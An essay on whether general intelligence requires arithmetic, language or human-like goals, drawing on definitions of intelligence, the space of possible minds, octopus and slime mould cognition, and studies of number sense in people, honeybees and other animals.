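# Cognitive diversity among possible minds: intelligence without arithmetic, language or human-like goals

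## What it means for an intelligent mind to lack arithmetic, language or human goals

Intelligence, broadly defined, is an agent's general ability to achieve goals or solve new problems across many situations. People who can plan a journey or mend a pump can usually also count exactly, meaning they can tell a set of n things from a set of n + 1 for any n. They speak a language, a system of symbols and rules that can express unlimited new meanings. They also want a fairly predictable range of things, such as food, safety, company, status and their children's welfare. Philosophers, animal behaviour researchers, astronomers and AI researchers have all asked whether intelligence and these traits must occur together or only happen to do so in humans.

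*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and a single example cannot show which of its features intelligence requires and which are coincidental. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and reasoning tests, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman named the g-factor. But this correlation describes how abilities vary among people, who all have human brains. It leaves open whether another kind of mind could have one of these abilities and lack another entirely. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the roboticist Murray Shanahan makes the same point about consciousness, suggesting that awareness of the world, emotion and the capacity to suffer occur together in humans but might occur separately in a machine.

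A definition of intelligence can also assume language and arithmetic without anyone noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues judge whether an AI system matches a well-educated adult by scoring it on ten abilities, each worth ten per cent. One of the ten is reading and writing, and another is mathematics. A being with neither could score at most 80 per cent, and it would lose more for speech recognition and quick sums, which fall under other headings. This scoring is reasonable for their purpose, but it cannot show whether intelligence requires number or language, because it already includes both.

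### Three definitions and what they leave out

No neutral authority can settle what counts as intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidate definitions and finds existing ones too centred on humans for a fair comparison with machines. Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that such definitions are more or less satisfactory for a purpose, rather than simply right or wrong. Carnap had seen scholars argue over "probability" when some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and others meant a long-run frequency. Similarly, two people who use "intelligence" differently may seem to disagree about whether aliens would know arithmetic when they have different aliens in mind.

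The most general definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

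- π is the agent, which means any rule that takes the history so far and yields the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and yields the agent's next observation and its next reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
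- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

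One of their examples shows how the measure treats number. An agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, "one head" is right half the time and no other guess does better. If they are strongly biased, a different guess does better. An agent that keeps a tally will find this out, and so will one with only a rough sense of which result turns up most. Counting raises the agent's score only through the reward it brings. The tester records that reward as a number, but the agent need only respond to more and less of it.

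Legg and Hutter also explicitly avoid requiring language. The easy way to give a person a goal is to explain it, but they judged that a general measure could not assume an agent could follow an explanation, since even cats and dogs mostly cannot. They used reward instead, as an animal trainer does. They describe intelligence as the *effect* of capacities, possibly including some that humans lack, and do not list which ones an agent needs. Their measure gives little weight to skill at a single narrow task, so they rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

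The case of goals is less simple, because Legg and Hutter's formula requires the agent to pursue reward, though the environment decides what earns it. A clever agent that ignored the reward because it cared about something else would score badly. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system.

The formula also leaves out the agent's inner workings, so efficiency, understanding and consciousness matter only to the extent that they change performance. Its dependence on the reference computer is a serious weakness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a perverse choice of computer can put the theoretical agent with the best possible score on the original measure arbitrarily close to the bottom, and can put any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds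 that environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor outright.

These objections apply to arithmetic in particular. A reference computer with a built-in addition instruction would give short descriptions, and therefore heavy weights, to environments where reward depends on sums. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of computer to matter little for highly capable agents if the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter's cases are also deliberately contrived, but the formula is still only as neutral about arithmetic as its reference computer.

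Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used a looser definition. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) takes intelligence to be "the ability to solve hard problems" and refuses to define it more strictly. His examples are the problems a species must solve to build spaceships and long-distance communication systems. He also requires speed. Evolution took something like a trillion bird-years to discover flight, and people needed only hundreds of person-years, so he credits the people with intelligence and not the birds. His definition does not require arithmetic or language. Minsky went on to argue that every evolving intelligence would discover arithmetic, but that is a further claim that needs its own support. The definition also does not specify which problems are hard, or for whom, and his examples favour creatures that do engineering because they are all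 feats of human engineering.

The astronomer Jill Tarter, who spent decades in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), defines intelligence in *Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell* (2004) as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". Tarter and Miller's *Detecting Intelligence* gives a shorter version, the ability to build a transmitter, because a transmitter is what a telescope can detect. Tarter calls her definitions purely pragmatic and admits their human bias. By 2018 she wanted to drop the word "intelligence". Cofield (2018), in *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says*, reports that she told a scientific committee that "we can't define intelligence" and that technology serves only as a proxy for it.

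Tarter defines intelligence as the ability to build a transmitter, which selects for numerate engineers. Whyte, in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, points out that humans could not have built radio telescopes without geometry, and finds it implausible that anyone else could build them without some mathematics of their own. This isn't a proof, but a counterexample is hard to imagine. The definition probably favours language users too. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) credits language, especially in writing, with letting inventions outlive their inventors and letting people divide up work, and a large transmitter surely needs both. By this definition, intelligent aliens almost certainly do arithmetic, but this result comes from the definition and shows nothing about minds in general. Whyte mentions a creature that might see radio waves as people see light. It could detect a signal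 without a telescope, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to know number theory.

### Concepts and representations

The number of eggs in a carton does not depend on anyone looking at them. A shopper who can pick out twelve eggs, twelve chairs and twelve strokes of a clock has a *concept* of twelve. A concept is an internal way of grouping or describing things that a mind can reuse in new situations. A *representation* is an internal state that encodes something. When the shopper thinks about the eggs, a state of the brain, presumably a pattern of neural activity, represents how many there are.

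Whyte, drawing on the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, observes that the Pythagorean theorem is also true on planets orbiting other stars, but that this does not mean anyone there has thought of it. A species with a different history might never form the ideas needed to state it.

Minsky explains why a mind would use concepts. If a scene has 50 features, each either present or absent, there are 2^50 possible combinations, about a quadrillion. A creature that stored whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. To learn, it has to group features into units that recur, but this requirement doesn't determine which units it must use.

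Shanahan contrasts language-like representations, whose parts a system can separate and recombine, with the distributed representations found in neural networks, which encode information as patterns across many units. He recalls watching an early DeepMind program learn the video game *Space Invaders*. It played badly for hours, then became very good, but it never seemed to him to grasp the game as a person does, in terms of objects, movements and simple rules. That was his impression from watching the screen, and behaviour alone is weak evidence about what a system represents.

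### Four ways to lack a capacity

A capacity is something a mind can do, such as counting exactly or using language. A mind can lack a capacity in several senses. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle noted that people call someone "a knower" either because humans are the sort of creature that can know things or because that person has learned grammar. He also separated having knowledge from using it, a distinction that *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics* traces to his early work.

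One way to lack an ability is never to have developed it. An adult who never went to school cannot read, but nothing is wrong with their eyes or brain, and they could probably learn with a year of lessons.

**Being unable to acquire it.** A dog cannot read either, and no number of lessons will help.

A woman who reads well keeps that ability during a week at the beach when she never opens a book. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, notes that a person can have a general ability without any opportunity to exercise it. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* compares this with a vase, which stays fragile while it is in bubble wrap.

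A mind can act in line with a body of knowledge, such as arithmetic, without representing it. Someone laying a table puts one fork beside each plate. The forks end up equal in number to the plates, but the person need not have counted or thought of any number. Similarly, beaver dams solve a real engineering problem, and Minsky attributes the solution to machinery that the beavers' genes build, since no beaver could work it out from scratch.

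The unschooled adult, the dog and the woman on the beach look the same to an observer because none of them is reading, so telling them apart requires intervening. Reading lessons would distinguish the adult from the dog, and an urgent letter would show that the woman can read. The person with the forks may instead appear to have an ability they lack. To test this, one could put the plates in another room and ask for the right number of forks in a single trip. Someone who can only match forks to plates one by one, and has no other way to carry the quantity across, will fail.

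The distinctions matter when someone says that a people, an animal or a machine "has no arithmetic". Nobody alive in 1800 could build a radio transmitter, so by Tarter's definition, taken literally, humans were not yet intelligent. It would be odd to conclude that people in 1800 had a different kind of mind from their descendants, who developed the skill.

Lacking a goal is slightly different from lacking arithmetic or language, because a goal is not an ability. A mind can understand a goal without having it, as an anthropologist may understand a people's code of honour in detail without caring about honour. A mind can also pursue a familiar thing for an unfamiliar reason. Most people want money as an instrumental goal, to pay for something else, whereas a miser wants it as a final goal, for its own sake. A mind with no human final goals might still seek energy, tools or information as instrumental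 goals, and an observer might think it quite human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, applies only to final goals.

### Possible, existing and common minds

One can claim that an intelligent mind without arithmetic is possible, that one exists, or that most intelligent minds lack arithmetic. The second claim is stronger than the first, the third is much stronger still, and each needs different evidence. To support the first, it is enough to describe such a mind and show that nothing rules it out. The second needs only one example. The third needs either a fair sample of minds or a good theory of how minds arise, and nobody has much of a sample, since humans are the usual example. SETI researchers care most about the third claim because the design of a message depends on who is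 likely to receive it.

"Need not" means only that such a mind is possible. "An intelligent being need not have arithmetic" is true if an intelligent being without arithmetic could exist, even if none ever does. Discovering that every civilisation in the galaxy uses arithmetic would not refute this, but it would make the statement much less interesting to anyone composing a message to them.

A mind can be possible in a weaker or stronger sense. Legg and Hutter discuss a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of prepared answers. They allow that such a machine is logically possible, but the table would be unfeasibly large. An intelligence without arithmetic that was possible only in that sense would show that intelligence need not include arithmetic, but it would give a biologist or an engineer no reason to expect one. A brain that could evolve, or a machine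 that somebody could afford to build, would be a much stronger case.

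## The space of possible minds and how brains can differ

Studying which minds could evolve or be built requires a way to compare minds without using the human mind as the standard. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested one, the "space of possible minds", which covers all minds that could exist, whether they evolve, are built in a laboratory or never exist at all. As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy recounts in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted to study how systems resemble each other and how they differ, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without, as many philosophers had. This would involve surveying what various minds can do and exploring which mechanisms could produce those abilities.

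This approach divides the question "Does a bee have a mind?" into smaller ones, such as whether a bee can remember where it fed yesterday and whether it can compare two routes before flying either. A creature may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so many dimensions are needed to describe its place in the space of possible minds.

Sloman thought that there are jumps between kinds of mind. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) describes a purely reactive system, which responds as soon as something triggers it unless another reaction interferes. Such a system cannot lay out several possible actions and choose between them before acting. A deliberative system can, and making a reactive system faster will not make it deliberative. Another jump comes when a system gains a notation whose symbols can nest to any depth. Language and exact number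 both seem to require such a jump, because both are unlimited. A creature with twenty separate number labels could learn a few more without gaining a rule for continuing the sequence.

The same talk pairs the space of designs with a space of niches, which Sloman treats as sets of requirements that a design can meet well or badly. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, while a human baby is helpless but may grow up to be a quantum physicist. Which design is better depends on the niche, and Sloman expects such comparisons to end in trade-offs more often than in a yes or no. He makes the same complaint about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because a machine could pass it and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner. For arithmetic, the pairing suggests asking which niches require it, as a trading city surely does and a reef full of crabs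 perhaps doesn't.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a well-known picture of the space of possible minds as a sphere, with all humans inside one tiny dot. A wider region around the dot holds minds that might be much smarter than people but would still be people in some sense, and a still wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds everything else that could count as a mind. The dot is small because humans belong to one sexually reproducing species and share a brain architecture, meaning how the brain's parts are organised and what they do. AI designs have no such common inheritance, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This comparison conflates physical similarity with mental similarity. People and petunias share molecular machinery some two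 billion years old, but petunias presumably have no thoughts, and shared parts are a poor guide to similar thinking.

Yampolskiy tries to define the space of minds mathematically by treating every mind as software. He argues that if minds are wholly physical, any mind can be accurately simulated. A simulation is a program, and a program is a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number, so every mind corresponds to a number. The numbers that encode minds are scattered among those that encode nothing of interest. Yampolskiy points out that no general procedure can separate the two, because of a theorem by the logician Henry Rice about what can be decided about programs. He also concedes that a string does nothing until something runs it, so he requires each mind to have a body, real or simulated.

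In a 2016 essay, Shanahan proposed a simpler map that places minds on two axes, how human-like they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have. An adult human is high on both, and a brick is low on both. The interesting region is the one for beings that are richly conscious but nothing like people. Separate axes distinguish human-likeness from consciousness, which people often confuse. Shanahan also tends to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. But human-likeness is a coarse measure for studying number and language, because an animal with human-like emotions and no words could get the same score as a machine with words and no emotions.

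### Maps with empty regions

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place real systems on three maps of this kind, each with three axes. They use "cognition" to mean any capacity to sense, process and act on information, which covers far more than intelligence.

| Map | Axes | Some of the systems on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly systems without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime mould, small robots made of living cells |
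| Animals with neurons, and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Ant colonies, honeybees, humans, robot swarms |
| Pairings of a human and an AI system | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | The early chatbot ELIZA, robot vacuum cleaners, large language models |

On all three maps, the known systems cluster together and leave large regions empty. On the second, animals spread out along the agency axis, while machines cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Agency here means a system's ability to keep itself in existence by managing its interactions with its surroundings. Solé and colleagues measure it, in principle, by how much a system's expected survival changes when it changes how it chooses actions. A hare can die if it chooses badly. A chess computer scores close to zero however well it plays, because its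 moves don't affect whether it goes on existing, and its owner can always switch it off and restart it.

Solé and colleagues attribute the empty regions to evolutionary history, physical limits and the limits of engineering. Evolution tends to produce only the few workable designs that past evolution, energy constraints and local ecology favour. Some combinations may be unstable or physically impossible. Engineers mostly build with materials and timescales they already know how to handle.

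The third map shows that a region can be empty even when the minds that would fill it are possible. For most of the history of computing, the region for complex AI systems that exchange rich language with people was almost empty, until large language models filled it.

A design can also be out of reach from one starting point but easy to reach from another. Sloman suspects that no change of surroundings could make a frog's egg grow into a giraffe, and he leaves open whether a long line of frogs could ever evolve into giraffes. He also thinks it may be physically impossible to assemble an adult human brain from parts, although every adult human has grown one.

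Solé and colleagues place the systems on their maps relative to one another, on axes without units, so the width of a gap means little. They believe some of the gaps reflect deep constraints, and they may be right, but showing this for any particular gap would take a separate argument, for instance about energy or stability. If no known animal combined high intelligence with no sense of number, that would be weak evidence that the combination cannot exist, particularly since all the animals on the map evolved on one planet.

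### The octopus

Some animals already have quite strange neural architectures. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of a dog than of other invertebrates, and most of them are in its arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain, 120 to 180 million for the two optic lobes behind the eyes, and 350 million for the eight arms. Other counts look different mainly because some biologists include the optic lobes in the brain. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (Sivitilli, Smith and Gire, 2022) includes them and gives the brain 170 million neurons.

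Relatively few nerve fibres connect an octopus's brain to its arms. Sivitilli and colleagues report about 18 million sensory neurons in the suckers but only 140,000 fibres carrying signals to the brain, about one for every 130 sensory neurons. Another 32,000 fibres run from the brain to the arms, which have some 3 million motor neurons driving their muscles. The brain therefore cannot receive everything the suckers detect, and it has too few outgoing fibres to command each motor neuron separately.

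This arrangement suits the animal's niche. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms to find and manipulate visually hidden items* describes how octopuses swim to a promising spot by sight, then push their arms blindly into crevices to feel for prey. The arms have no joints and can bend in any direction at any point. Engineers can plan the seven angles of a robot arm with seven joints, but Sivitilli and colleagues argue that planning every bend of an octopus arm centrally would take more computation than any brain could supply.

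On their account, the brain picks an action, such as reaching, fetching or rejecting, and sends a general signal down the arm. Clusters of neurons along the arm, called ganglia, then set the details based on what the suckers touch and taste. When an octopus fetches food, one wave of muscle activity travels outward from the base of the arm and another inward from the suckers holding the food. The arm bends where the waves meet, roughly halfway, forming a temporary elbow in the right place to bring the food to the mouth. The elbow's position depends on where the food is, but the brain doesn't need to calculate it.

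Much of the evidence comes from arms that experimenters have cut off or disconnected from the brain. Carls-Diamante describes early studies in which the suckers of a severed arm went on grasping whatever touched them for up to three hours. When the experimenter pricked the arm, it pulled away and bent to bring its suckers towards the needle. Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues, in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001), cut the connection between arm and brain and then stimulated the arm electrically or by touch. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact animal, with a bend travelling towards the tip, as Scientific American's *Octopus Arm Has a Mind of Its Own* describes. This is good evidence that the arm contains the circuits for reaching, but weaker evidence about how the choice to reach is made, because the experimenters triggered the movement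 themselves.

In humans, neighbouring patches of the motor cortex control neighbouring parts of the body, roughly like a map. *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, by Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues, reports no such map in the octopus. According to Carls-Diamante, stimulating the octopus's highest motor centres moved several arms at once, never a single chosen arm, and stimulating different spots could produce the same movement. She concludes that the octopus brain cannot map the body point by point.

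That conclusion may be too strong. Sivitilli and colleagues cite a later experiment in which octopuses reached into a two-way maze with an arm they could not see, and came to favour the side that held a reward. Their brains therefore seem to have some control over where an individual arm goes. An electrode is also a crude substitute for the brain's own signals. And vertebrates rely on local circuits too, though much less than octopuses do. The spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking, and can pull a hand off a hot stove before the brain responds.

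A thin connection also affects what the animal can learn. In work that Sivitilli and colleagues review, octopuses failed to learn to tell objects apart by weight when handling them, even though the arm muscles presumably have to pull harder on a heavier object. This is probably because information about the arm's effort stays in the arm. A person can tell which of two cups is heavier by lifting them because that information reaches parts of the brain that compare and remember things. Two animals with equally sharp senses could therefore form different concepts because their nerves are connected differently.

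Octopuses are capable animals despite this, or perhaps because of it. They get quicker at opening jars with food inside, and they change how they tackle clams by trial and error. Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has some consciousness of its own, though she acknowledges growing evidence that octopus experience is unified. The jar and clam experiments didn't test number or language, but they show that a nervous system quite unlike the human one can support flexible problem solving. It is therefore risky to infer what an animal can think from what a human brain would need to think it.

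### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a much more extreme case, since it has no neurons. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, and fluid pulses through them as their walls contract. In a maze with food at two points, it tends to end up as a tube along a short route between them.

Solé and colleagues describe the process with equations that also apply to electrical circuits. At any moment the fluid divides among the tubes in the way that wastes least energy, where

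waste = ½ × Σ (L / D) × Q², summed over all the tubes

- L is the length of a tube.
- D is its conductivity, which is higher for a thicker tube.
- Q is the flow through it.

Suppose two equally thick tubes join the food sources, one 1 cm long and the other 2 cm, and one unit of fluid has to get across. If half went through each tube, the waste would be 0.375. If two-thirds went through the short tube, the waste would be 0.333, the lowest of any split. The fluid settles into that split without anything calculating it, just as a current divides between two wires.

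Both tubes are still in use at this point. The long one disappears because tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow thicker and tubes that carry little shrink. Suppose, as a simplification, that each tube's conductivity becomes proportional to the flow it has just carried. The short tube began with twice the flow of the long one, so it now conducts twice as well, and it is still half as long. It therefore gets four times the flow. At the next division it gets eight times, then sixteen, and by the tenth it carries about a thousand times as much as the long tube, which has almost disappeared. In a maze with many branches the same thing happens at every fork, and dead ends shrink because no fluid flows through them to the other side.

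No part of the mould ever holds a plan of the maze or compares the lengths of two routes. Each tube responds only to its own flow. Solé and colleagues conclude that the mould does not compute the answer in any representational sense. They attribute the result partly to the maze, whose walls rule out most of what the mould would otherwise do. The surviving tube lies along the route but does not represent it in the way a map does, since a walker can consult a map at home and the mould cannot consult the tube away from the route.

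Solé and colleagues report an objection to calling this intelligence: a definition loose enough to include the slime mould will include any system that responds to its surroundings or organises itself, and the word will then mean very little. Their comparison with circuits strengthens the objection, because nobody thinks a pair of wires is intelligent. A defender could reply that the mould's tubes, unlike ordinary wires, keep a trace of past flow, but so does a riverbed, which deepens where more water runs and then carries more water there.

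The objection seems right if intelligence has to be general, since finding short paths is a single narrow problem. Solé and colleagues would rather settle such cases by experiment, applying the methods of behavioural science to odd systems and seeing whether those methods prove useful. Even so, the mould finds a shorter route without measuring two lengths or comparing them, which undermines the common inference that finding one must involve both. It gets a result that fits the arithmetic without having any, like a person who lays one fork beside each plate.

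### Does the size of the space make strange minds likely?

The octopus and the slime mould are only two examples from an enormous space of possible minds. Yudkowsky considers just those minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. He writes that any claim about all minds therefore has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. He advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

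This is sensible advice against guessing, but the chances are not independent. A claim that follows from logic or mathematics holds for every mind in the space, however many there are. For example, no mind in Yudkowsky's set can contain two trillion bits of random data, because a trillion bits would be too few to describe it. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that the space contains minds with almost any *logically consistent* property. So the number of possible minds does not refute Minsky's argument that every evolving intelligence will discover arithmetic, and we have to examine his reasons.

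People also reason that because most possible mind designs are unlike humans, most of the minds humans ever meet will be unlike humans too. This conclusion goes further than Yudkowsky's argument.

It is not clear what "most" means in the claim that most possible minds are strange. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by repeatedly adding 1 to one mind's favourite number. In a second proof, he makes each new mind a nanosecond slower at every step than the last. This also works on a simulated human, so there are infinitely many human-like programs too. One can pair them off with all the other programs, as one can pair the even numbers with all the whole numbers, so neither group is larger. To say that strange minds are the majority, one must decide how much each program counts. Counting short programs more heavily, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, would again make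 the answer depend on the choice of reference computer. When Yampolskiy calls human minds a small subset of the whole, he is comparing the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived to all the minds that *could* exist.

Suppose that someone fixes the count and strange designs win by a trillion to one. The conclusion still does not follow, because nobody meets minds drawn at random from a list of designs. Nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, and yet a visitor to a library finds hardly any gibberish on the shelves, because people wrote the books. What matters is how minds come about:

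P(strange) = Σ P(process) × P(strange, given that process), summed over the processes that produce minds

Suppose, using invented figures, that nine-tenths of the minds people meet come from a process that produces a strange mind a tenth of the time, and the rest come from a process that always produces one. The chance that a mind someone meets is strange is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19 per cent. The trillion-to-one ratio does not enter the calculation. It would matter only if some process gave every design on the whole list an equal chance, and no known process does.

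Evolution can only modify creatures that have already survived, and it puts them all under similar pressures. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists these as self-preservation, reproduction, status and the need to deal with others of one's kind. Animals also face many different tasks at which failure means death, which he says favours general ability over narrow skill. He therefore treats all animal intelligence as a single point in the space of possible minds, or at most a little cloud. The octopus suggests that the cloud is fairly wide, because most of its neurons are in its arms, while our own lineage evolved under similar pressures and has most of them in the head. A shared evolutionary process may therefore shape what minds are for more than how they are laid out.

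Engineers are freer than evolution because they don't have to start from a living ancestor. Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), therefore expects the space of artificial designs to be even larger than the space of biological ones. In practice, engineers use little of that freedom because they build what they know how to build and what somebody wants. Still, Sloman mentions experimenters who used simulated evolution to produce neural networks for controlling robots and sometimes got networks that worked but that nobody could understand.

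A large language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then train it further with rewards for solving problems, and they favour versions that users like. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy calls the resulting models ghosts or spirits, as opposed to animals, and says they start from a different point in the space of intelligences. He thinks commercial pressure shapes them far more than survival does. But he admits that this "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence is muddled, because the models have learned from so much that humans made.

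This confusion counts against the argument from size. A language model's architecture is less like a human brain than an octopus's is, but the model has learned from human writing. Whether the octopus or the model should think more like a person depends on which similarity matters more, and counting possible designs can't settle that. There is even less evidence about extraterrestrials, since evolution presumably produced them or their makers, and it has been observed only on Earth.

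## Number in people without number words and in animals

An accountant and a hunter whose language has no word for seven have the same kind of brain, although they may use numbers very differently. Comparing such people shows which parts of numeracy come with the human brain and which parts people have to learn. Studies of animals show how much numerical ability can develop without a human brain.

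### From a glance to arithmetic

Someone who sees three plums on a plate knows straight away that there are three. Psychologists call this subitizing, and it works for sets of up to three or four.

With larger sets, anyone who doesn't count has to rely on the approximate number sense, the ability to judge which of two sets is larger. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of their sizes. A bowl of 20 plums clearly holds more than a bowl of 10, but bowls of 19 and 20 look alike, even though the difference between one plum and two is obvious.

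A common model treats each glance at a set as a noisy measurement. The measurements centre on the true number, and their spread grows in proportion to it. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two sets, with a and b items, is then

P(correct) = Φ(|a − b| / (w × √(a² + b²)))

- w is the Weber fraction, which describes how noisy a person's estimates are. A smaller w means a sharper sense.
- Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. It gives 0.5, a pure guess, when the sets are equal, and it approaches 1 as they become easier to tell apart.

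Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, measured w in two groups of Brazilian adults and found averages of 0.24 and 0.19. A person with a w of 0.2 would pick the larger set about 99 per cent of the time with 10 against 20 or 100 against 200, because only the ratio matters, but only about 57 per cent of the time with 19 against 20. As sets get larger, telling n from n + 1 gets closer to guessing, so this sense cannot provide exact number by itself.

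People usually find the exact number of items in a set by counting. They recite number words in a fixed order, give one word to each item, and take the last word as the total. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, describe how children first learn the list as a string of meaningless words. They then learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Some time after learning "three" or "four", they grasp that counting will give them the size of any set they have words for. American children take a year or two to get from learning "one" to understanding this.

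In *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* (2019), the philosopher Markus Pantsar reserves the word "arithmetic" for systems of number words or symbols that have a rule for continuing the sequence and operations such as addition. He calls everything below this level proto-arithmetic. The simplest arithmetical system has one symbol, so that N is one, NN is two and NNN is three. English speakers have to memorise their number words one by one up to twelve, after which the words start to follow a pattern.

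Pantsar draws the line firmly because behaviour that involves no arithmetic is easy to describe in arithmetical terms. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants one doll and then another, secretly took one away, and found that the infants reacted when only a single doll appeared. She concluded that they could work out 1 + 1. Pantsar replies that they may only have kept track of two objects and noticed that one was missing, which requires no concept of number.

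### What animals do with quantity

Subitizing and the approximate number sense, or very similar abilities, seem to be widespread among animals. Pantsar cites New Zealand robins that can tell one, two, three and four items apart. Beyond four, they reliably notice a difference only when one set is at least twice as large as the other. Rats, other birds and fish give similar results. Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo (2021) report in *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* that researchers still disagree about whether a single mechanism handles all sets or a separate one tracks the first three or four objects.

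Animals often need only a rough sense of number, and number is often not what matters most. Gatto and colleagues describe cuttlefish that usually choose the larger group of shrimps, but prefer one live shrimp to two dead ones and one big shrimp to two small ones. Exact small numbers can still be useful. Pantsar points out that four foxes are a different threat from one wolf, even if the total amount of animal in view is the same.

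Some animals appear to count much higher. Desert ants find their way home partly by tracking how many steps they have taken. But an internal signal that grows slightly with each step would be enough for this, and the ants' navigation is no evidence that they could use the same signal to compare two piles of seeds. Chimpanzees and parrots have learned simple addition, but only after long training that began with people teaching them labels for quantities.

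### The honeybee dispute

The last common ancestor of vertebrates and insects lived at least 600 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. A number sense in insects would therefore probably have evolved independently of the one in vertebrates, an example of convergence. Honeybees are the main test case, and some researchers have proposed them as a model for contact with aliens.

In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues rewarded bees for choosing whichever display had fewer shapes. The bees then preferred a blank display to displays with shapes on them, as if they placed zero below one. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (2019), the team first showed each bee a few coloured shapes. If the shapes were blue, the reward was at the display with one more shape; if they were yellow, it was at the display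 with one fewer. The bees learned to choose correctly more often than expected by chance.

The number of items hardly ever changes without something else changing too. A card with one black square, 4 cm on each side, has 16 square centimetres of black and 16 cm of edge. A card with four black squares, each 2 cm on a side, has the same area of black but 32 cm of edge. A bee could pick the card with more squares just by picking the one with more edge.

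In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested this with the displays from the zero experiment. All the displays had the same area of black, but edge length rose with the number of shapes, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Spatial frequency, a measure of how much a display alternates between light and dark, also correlated with the number of shapes, at 0.92.

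Researchers trained 20 honeybees, half to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer, rewarding right choices with sugar water and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. When shown a new kind of shape, the bees followed the rule 71 per cent of the time. The researchers then separated number from other visual cues. In one test every card had two shapes, so a bee using only number would have no reason to prefer any card, but about two-thirds of choices went to the cards that the other cues favoured. In another test the cards with three shapes had less total edge length than the cards with two. Only 37 per cent of choices followed number, and bees trained to choose "more" tended to land on the cards with two.

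MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model of nine simulated neurons that responded only to spatial frequency, and it reproduced the zero result. A blank card has no edges or alternation of light and dark, so the model can place it at the bottom of the scale without any concept of zero.

This undermines the claim that the zero experiment demonstrates a number sense, but it doesn't show that bees lack one. The bees may have had some sense of number but given more weight to edge length, which was just as good a guide during training. Irrelevant cues also influence people, and accounted for half the variation in how adults compared sets of dots in an experiment that MaBouDi and colleagues cite. Some of the same researchers had also tested bumblebees with ten displays at once and found no sign that they relied on edge length, but the bumblebees might have gone by how long each display took to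 scan. Monkeys provide more convincing evidence because they matched a mixed sequence of shapes and tones to a picture with the same total number of squares, and sounds have no edges.

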